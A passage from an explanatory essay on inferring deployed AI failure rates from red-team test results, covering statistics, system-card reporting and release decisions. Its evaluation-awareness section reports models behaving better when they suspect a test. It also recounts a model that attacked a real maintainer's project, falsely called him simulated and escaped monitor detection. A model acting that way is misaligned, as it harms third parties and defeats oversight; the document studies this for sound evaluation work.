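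Sampling error does not explain these results. The researchers set the thresholds with only 200 curated prompts, so chance alone could have raised the error rate to about 9%, but most of the error rates were higher. When they set the main detector's threshold with an equally small number of real prompts, it produced fewer false alarms on other real prompts. Thresholds set on one collection of real prompts also worked better on the other collection than thresholds set on Dolly. Removing the WildChat prompts that contained obvious signs of an attack made little difference.

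These are a detector's errors, so they do not give a K for any model's failure rate, but they show how large M can be in practice. Under the M bound, the error rate can rise from 5% to 27.2% only if some kinds of prompt are at least 5.4 times as common among the real prompts as among the curated ones, or if prompts of the same apparent kind produce errors at different rates in the two sets.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, found a similar gap for detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. One detector scored above 0.98 out of 1 on a standard combined measure of accuracy when the test data came from the same source as its training data, but it wrongly flagged about a third of harmless prompts from public collections. Shire and Kim chose prompts on security topics to make the task hard, and they warn against reading the one-third figure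 as a deployment rate.

The researchers tried to fix the problem by training the detectors on extra harmless prompts that looked like attacks. This nearly eliminated false alarms on hard prompts they had curated themselves, but most false alarms on prompts from public collections remained, however many extra examples they added. They did not try adding examples from those public collections, which might have worked better. Similarly, if a developer trains a model on its red team's prompts, the failure rate could fall from 1.5% to 0.1% on the test but hardly change in use.

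In both studies the error rate was higher on prompts from outside the curated set. In OpenAI's case, the error rate was much lower in real use than on its challenging prompts. The difference is easy to explain after the fact, because OpenAI picked those prompts for having caused failures and Dolly contains mostly routine instructions. But most test sets mix routine and difficult prompts, and for those it is hard to guess even whether the test rate is too high or too low.

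### Models that recognise a test

All of the calculations so far assume that a model treats an input the same way in a test and in use. If it doesn't, matching the prompts perfectly is not enough. Suppose a model recognises a share d of the test prompts as tests and fails on a of those, and fails on b of the prompts it does not recognise. The test rate is

d × a + (1 − d) × b

With d = 90%, a = 0.5% and b = 10.5%, the test rate is 1.5%. If users send the same prompts with fewer signs of a test around them, so that the model suspects a test only 5% of the time, the deployment rate is 10%. That is nearly seven times the test rate, even though P and Q are the same distribution of prompts and M is therefore 1.

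Models can recognise many tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The main giveaways were in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

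In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on a harder mix of 746 transcripts. They measured the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three companies with closed models did best. Every model also rated conversations written by some Claude models as more like real use. Replacing the last few messages did not remove this effect, so a simulation that reuses old conversations can still contain traces of the model that wrote them.

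A model can recognise a test when asked without thinking about it unprompted, and can think about it without changing its behaviour. Williams and colleagues found that, in its reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested for alignment in 1.2% to 26.8% of responses to two groups of alignment tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. In their simulations based on real conversations, the rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use.

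The best evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test comes from experiments that remove that recognition. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that when OpenAI and Apollo Research did this to a model in 2025, misbehaviour reliably increased. A test rate from a model that knows it is being tested would therefore be too low an estimate of its deployment rate.

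The direction of the difference is not always so clear. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open models harmful requests from HarmBench with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. The rate fell to 13.2% when the introduction said that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. Calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's rate by 30 percentage points. Nayan and colleagues say that benchmark results make models look safer than they are, but their averages don't settle this, because models were also more careful when told that the situation was real. Telling a model that it is being graded is also a poor substitute for the model itself suspecting a test. Of the 15 correlations between their measures, only one was statistically significant,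 between a model's ability to detect tests and its resistance to changes of framing. Nayan and colleagues conclude that no single awareness score is a reliable guide to safety in deployment.

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise, and wrongly stated that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode in a safe simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person. The more they added, the more often Mythos 5 said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm someone real and was out of bounds. But when they let it continue its task with all 16 pieces, it attacked every time. A test made of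 direct questions would therefore have greatly underestimated how often the model attacks while carrying out the task.

Järviniemi and colleagues also found that models generally held back from bad behaviour when they suspected a test of their alignment. They think this may partly explain why a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, behaved better. A model that believes the situation is artificial can therefore fail less often if it thinks someone is assessing its conduct, or more often if it thinks nobody can get hurt. The researchers excluded GPT-6 Astra from this part of their study because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. They still recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, partly because some models believe they are in a simulation when they are not.

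Some evaluators have withheld results because models appeared to recognise the tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic as explaining that it left out full results from three scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model showed clear signs of recognising them and probably recognised them even when it did not say so. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did.

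Evaluators can partly check before release whether a model's recognition of tests distorts its failure rate. They can make the tests more realistic or suppress the recognition, then see whether failures increase. If the rate doesn't change, they have some evidence that recognition isn't distorting it. But the model may still suspect that it is being tested, and it may not mention this.

### What remains after release

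Once a model is in use, the developer can draw a random sample of real conversations and compare the failure rate with its forecast, as OpenAI has done. The developer then has data from P and no longer has to rely on assumptions about it, at least for the weeks sampled. The sample can also show changes in what users want and how attackers adapt, which nobody can determine before those people act.

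Some doubts remain after the release, including doubts about the judge. Järviniemi and colleagues report a related problem: according to Anthropic's own analysis of an incident, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged the behaviour because the model's mistaken reasoning made its actions look justified.

Developers also don't see all of their models' traffic. OpenAI's forecasts leave out temporary chats and business customers, and a company that publishes a model for anyone to download may see none of its use. Suppose a developer can monitor 80% of its traffic and finds that the model fails on exactly 0.01% of it. With no assumption about the other 20%, Manski's method gives a range for the failure rate across all traffic of 0.008% to just over 20%.

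## What developers report and what a release decision needs

Developers publish most of their red-team results in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. In its September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports how often the model refused a fixed set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. The set covers biological, violent and cybersecurity harms, and each refusal rate has a 95% interval. OpenAI explains that attacker models, including one called GPT-Red, wrote the prompts under instructions to defeat earlier GPT models, but its description does not include the number of prompts.

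This choice of prompts probably favours Astra over its predecessors, because a new model with just as many weaknesses would still do better on the set if its weaknesses were different from theirs. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used to produce training data. This helps show whether Astra has only learned to refuse the attacks it was trained on, but that attacker also targeted earlier models.

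### Caveats and missing estimands

OpenAI warns that the older models' results on these jailbreaks do not represent their performance on real traffic. The same is true of Astra's better results. OpenAI attaches similar warnings to failure rates in at least five other places in the card, including its tests for users under 18 and its tests of deception in coding. It had already used this kind of warning for GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

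The warnings rule out one reading of the rates, but a reader of the jailbreak results still has to guess whether the 95% interval refers to new responses to the same prompts or to new prompts from the same attackers.

Developers also change their prompt sets between models. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI adapted the StrongREJECT benchmark and removed every example that all its models had consistently handled safely, because the test had become too easy. This makes differences between models easier to detect, but it also raises the failure rate. If 250 of the 400 prompts in the running example had been that easy, removing them would have raised the same model's failure rate from 1.5% (6 in 400) to 4% (6 in 150).

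The measured failure rate also depends on the number of attempts. Gray Swan, a company that builds red-teaming tools, tested Astra with 1,810 prompt-injection attacks. OpenAI reports an estimated success rate of 8.5% over 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5% alone is compatible with a single-attempt rate anywhere from 0.6%, if all the attacks are equally likely to work, to 8.5%, if some always work and the rest never do. OpenAI's chart therefore also includes rates for one and ten attempts.

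Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports an even wider range of results for one model. According to VentureBeat, one attack of this kind never succeeded in 200 attempts when the model was in a restricted coding environment. When the model was operating a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the attack had succeeded at least once in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the rate would have reached 78.6% after about eight attempts, so some targets must be much harder to attack than others. Publishing all these figures is more useful than averaging them, because readers can pick the one that matches how they use the model.

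### Kaur's audit and the Claude 2 figure

Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures by AI developers and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of failures and tests. None of the disclosures included the information about related prompts that a reader would need to interpret such a result. Kaur calls the review preliminary.

The only complete result is apparently Claude 2's 4 failures in 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and counted a failure when the model produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. If one such response out of five was enough, the 4 prompts produced between 4 and 20 harmful responses out of 1,640. That is 0.24% to 1.22% of responses, compared with a failure rate of 1.22% per prompt. Readers could have calculated both rates if Anthropic had also reported the number of harmful responses.

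Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 entries for each category of harm. The entries include the counts, the number of responses per prompt, the correlation between related prompts, and the distance between the test prompts and each part of the expected traffic. Developers already have most of this information when they run the test.

### What research papers say about their intervals

Some recent papers are more explicit than system cards about the limits of their results. *MemForm*, the benchmark of attacks on AI agents' memory, presents its success rates as suitable for controlled comparisons, not as estimates of how common attacks are in deployment. It counts a question only if the agent answers it properly both without memory and with a clean memory. Because this makes the set of questions differ between models, the paper also warns against using the rates to rank models by safety.

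*Cortex* (Dinu and Zeba, 2026), a paper on supervising coding agents, resamples whole test cases to get an interval, but adds that "population inference still requires a representative cluster sample". If every case gives the same result, the interval shrinks to a single point, which the paper says is not evidence of certainty about the population.

They also separate two ways of averaging. Suppose testers try 90 cases once each without success, then try 10 promising cases 20 times each and succeed half the time. Pooling all the attempts gives 100 successes in 290, or 34%. Averaging the rates of the 100 cases gives 5%. Red-teamers spend more attempts where they are succeeding, so a percentage reported alone could be either figure.

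### Turning evidence into a decision

Better reporting would not settle whether to release a model. Greenland and Rafi point out that neither reading of an interval is enough for that decision when the background assumptions are uncertain. Decision-makers also need prior probabilities that include their doubts about the assumptions, and a measure of costs.

Suppose a company releases any model whose 95% interval stays below 5%. The model that failed on 6 of 400 prompts passes, because its interval ends at 3.24%. But a company using this rule treats the assumptions behind the interval as known facts and applies the same limit to rude remarks and weapons instructions. Greenland and Rafi think accept-or-reject rules like this persist because better methods are complex and unfamiliar, and because people haven't agreed on a simple replacement.

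Kaur offers a fairly simple method that includes costs. A developer should release a model if

P(unsafe) × cost of an unsafe release ≤ P(safe) × cost of an unnecessary delay

Let L be the cost of an unsafe release divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay, and let O₀ be the odds before the test that the model is unsafe. Let Λ be the likelihood ratio of the test result for an unsafe model against a safe one. Multiplying O₀ by Λ gives the odds after the test, so the rule becomes

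Λ ≤ 1 / (L × O₀)

In Kaur's example, a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay and initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. To justify release, the test result has to be at least 100 times as probable for a safe model as for an unsafe one. If unsafe models fail on 1% of prompts and safe ones on 0.5%, this takes 915 prompts without a failure. It takes 92,097 if the failure rates are 0.01% and 0.005%.

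The same rule works when there are some failures. Suppose unsafe models fail on 3% of prompts like the 400 in the running example, and safe models on 1.5%. For 6 failures,

Λ = 2⁶ × (0.97 / 0.985)³⁹⁴ = 0.15

Starting from even odds, the chance that the model is unsafe falls to about 13%. The developer should release the model if an unsafe release would do less than 6.6 times as much harm as a delay. If the developer had started with a 20% chance that the model was unsafe, the limit would be about 26 times.

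### Adding doubt about the test

This calculation assumes that an unsafe model would behave like one on the test. It might not, either because it recognises the test or because the testers' prompts miss its weakness. Let d be the probability that a model which is unsafe in use does just as well on the test as a safe one. The likelihood ratio is then

d + (1 − d) × Λ

The table shows the largest value of L at which the developer should release the model, starting from even odds.

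| Value of d | 6 failures in 400 | 24 failures in 1,600 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 | about 1,900 |
| 1% | 6.3 | 95 |
| 10% | 4.2 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 2 |

Quadrupling the number of prompts makes the case for release almost 300 times as strong if there is no doubt about the test, but little more than twice as strong if there is a 10% doubt. With that much doubt, no number of prompts can raise the limit above 10. Kaur's regulator, who needs a limit of at least 100, could not approve the model on this test unless d was below 1%. For a severe harm, a developer would often gain more from lowering d, for example by making the test more realistic or trying the procedure on a control model, than from adding prompts.

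Some release decisions don't require a failure rate. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an independent test of whether the OpenAI model could help with biological misuse. SecureBio got access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. With the separate biological filters switched off, an early variant of the model rarely refused requests in SecureBio's benchmark on evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the benchmark, and released the model on 17 November.

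Anyone could see that the weakness was worth fixing without estimating how often users would make such requests. The variants with full production safeguards had refused the task throughout, so OpenAI was repairing one layer of protection while another was working. The perfect result after the repair applies only to that task, and different requests might get through.

### The case for a single number

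Companies and regulators can reasonably object that they have no time for all this. A company has to decide whether to release a model, and waiting for better evidence is also a decision with drawbacks. A regulator needs a rule that every company can understand and officials can enforce. If each developer reports a range based on its own assumptions, the most optimistic developer will appear to have the safest model. A single failure rate on a fixed test avoids this problem, even if the test is imperfect.

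This is a good argument for fixed tests with limits set in advance. A regulator could require a model to fail on no more than 2% of a particular list of prompts, and could enforce that limit without knowing anything about deployment. But someone still has to justify the 2%, which requires a view about how failures on the list relate to harm in use. Developers would also train their models to pass. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep test prompts under controlled access to slow this down.

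If the limit is meant to apply to deployment, the test rate should not be compared directly with it. Suppose the regulator's limit is a deployment failure rate of 0.05%. The observed rate of 1.5% is 30 times the limit, and the upper end of its interval is 65 times the limit. The model therefore meets the limit if users' inputs cause failures less than a thirtieth as often as the test prompts do, or less than a sixty-fifth as often if officials use the more cautious upper end. The decision depends on this ratio, so officials can ask the developer for evidence about it.

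A bias analysis that gives a range for the deployment rate can also give the probability that the rate exceeds a limit. The earlier analysis gave a range of 0.0013% to 0.18%. Under the same assumptions, there is about a 17% chance that the rate is above the 0.05% limit. By Kaur's rule, the developer should release the model if exceeding the limit would be less than about five times as bad as an unnecessary delay.

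The 17% is as easy to use as the 1.5%, and it includes uncertainty about both the count and how test results relate to deployment. It depends on the evaluator's judgement, which a developer could bias in its own favour. A regulator can reduce this risk by setting the range of ratios, or by requiring every developer to use the least favourable ratio from its past releases. Comparing the 1.5% directly with a deployment limit also involves a judgement, because it treats the ratio as 1.

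### A full report of 6 failures in 400

A report on the running example can include everything a reader needs in less than a page. Suppose the 400 prompts were attempts to get help with fraud. With so few responses, people can read all of them, and they should. If they read only 100 of the 394 responses that passed and found no missed failures, there could still be about ten among the rest. The report might read:

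*Eight members of our staff wrote 50 prompts each to get help with fraud from the model. They finished writing before they saw any of its responses, and we tested all 400 prompts.*

*We set the model up as in our public product and collected one response to each prompt in a new conversation. Two fraud investigators read every response and agreed that 6 of the 400 (1.5%) gave usable help. The 6 failures came from five of the eight writers.*

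*The exact 95% interval is 0.55% to 3.24%. It refers to further prompts that the same people might write under the same instructions, and it assumes that prompts fail independently. It does not refer to our users' requests.*

*We expect the failure rate across all user requests to be about a hundredth of the test rate. For our last three models, the ratio was 1/30, 1/90 and 1/370. Three models are few, so we also relied on our own judgement in assuming a 95% chance that the ratio is between 1/1,000 and 1/10. This gives a deployment rate of 0.0013% to 0.18%, with a 17% chance that it is above our limit of 0.05%. Without this assumption, the test does not rule out any deployment rate.*

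*In the four weeks after release, we will draw 200,000 replies at random and have a judge model search them for help with fraud. The investigators will read every reply that it flags and a random sample of the others. More than 100 failures would put the observed rate above our limit. More than 360, or fewer than 3, would put it outside the range we gave. We will publish the count in every case. The sample will leave out temporary chats, and it cannot tell us about attacks that nobody has tried by then.*
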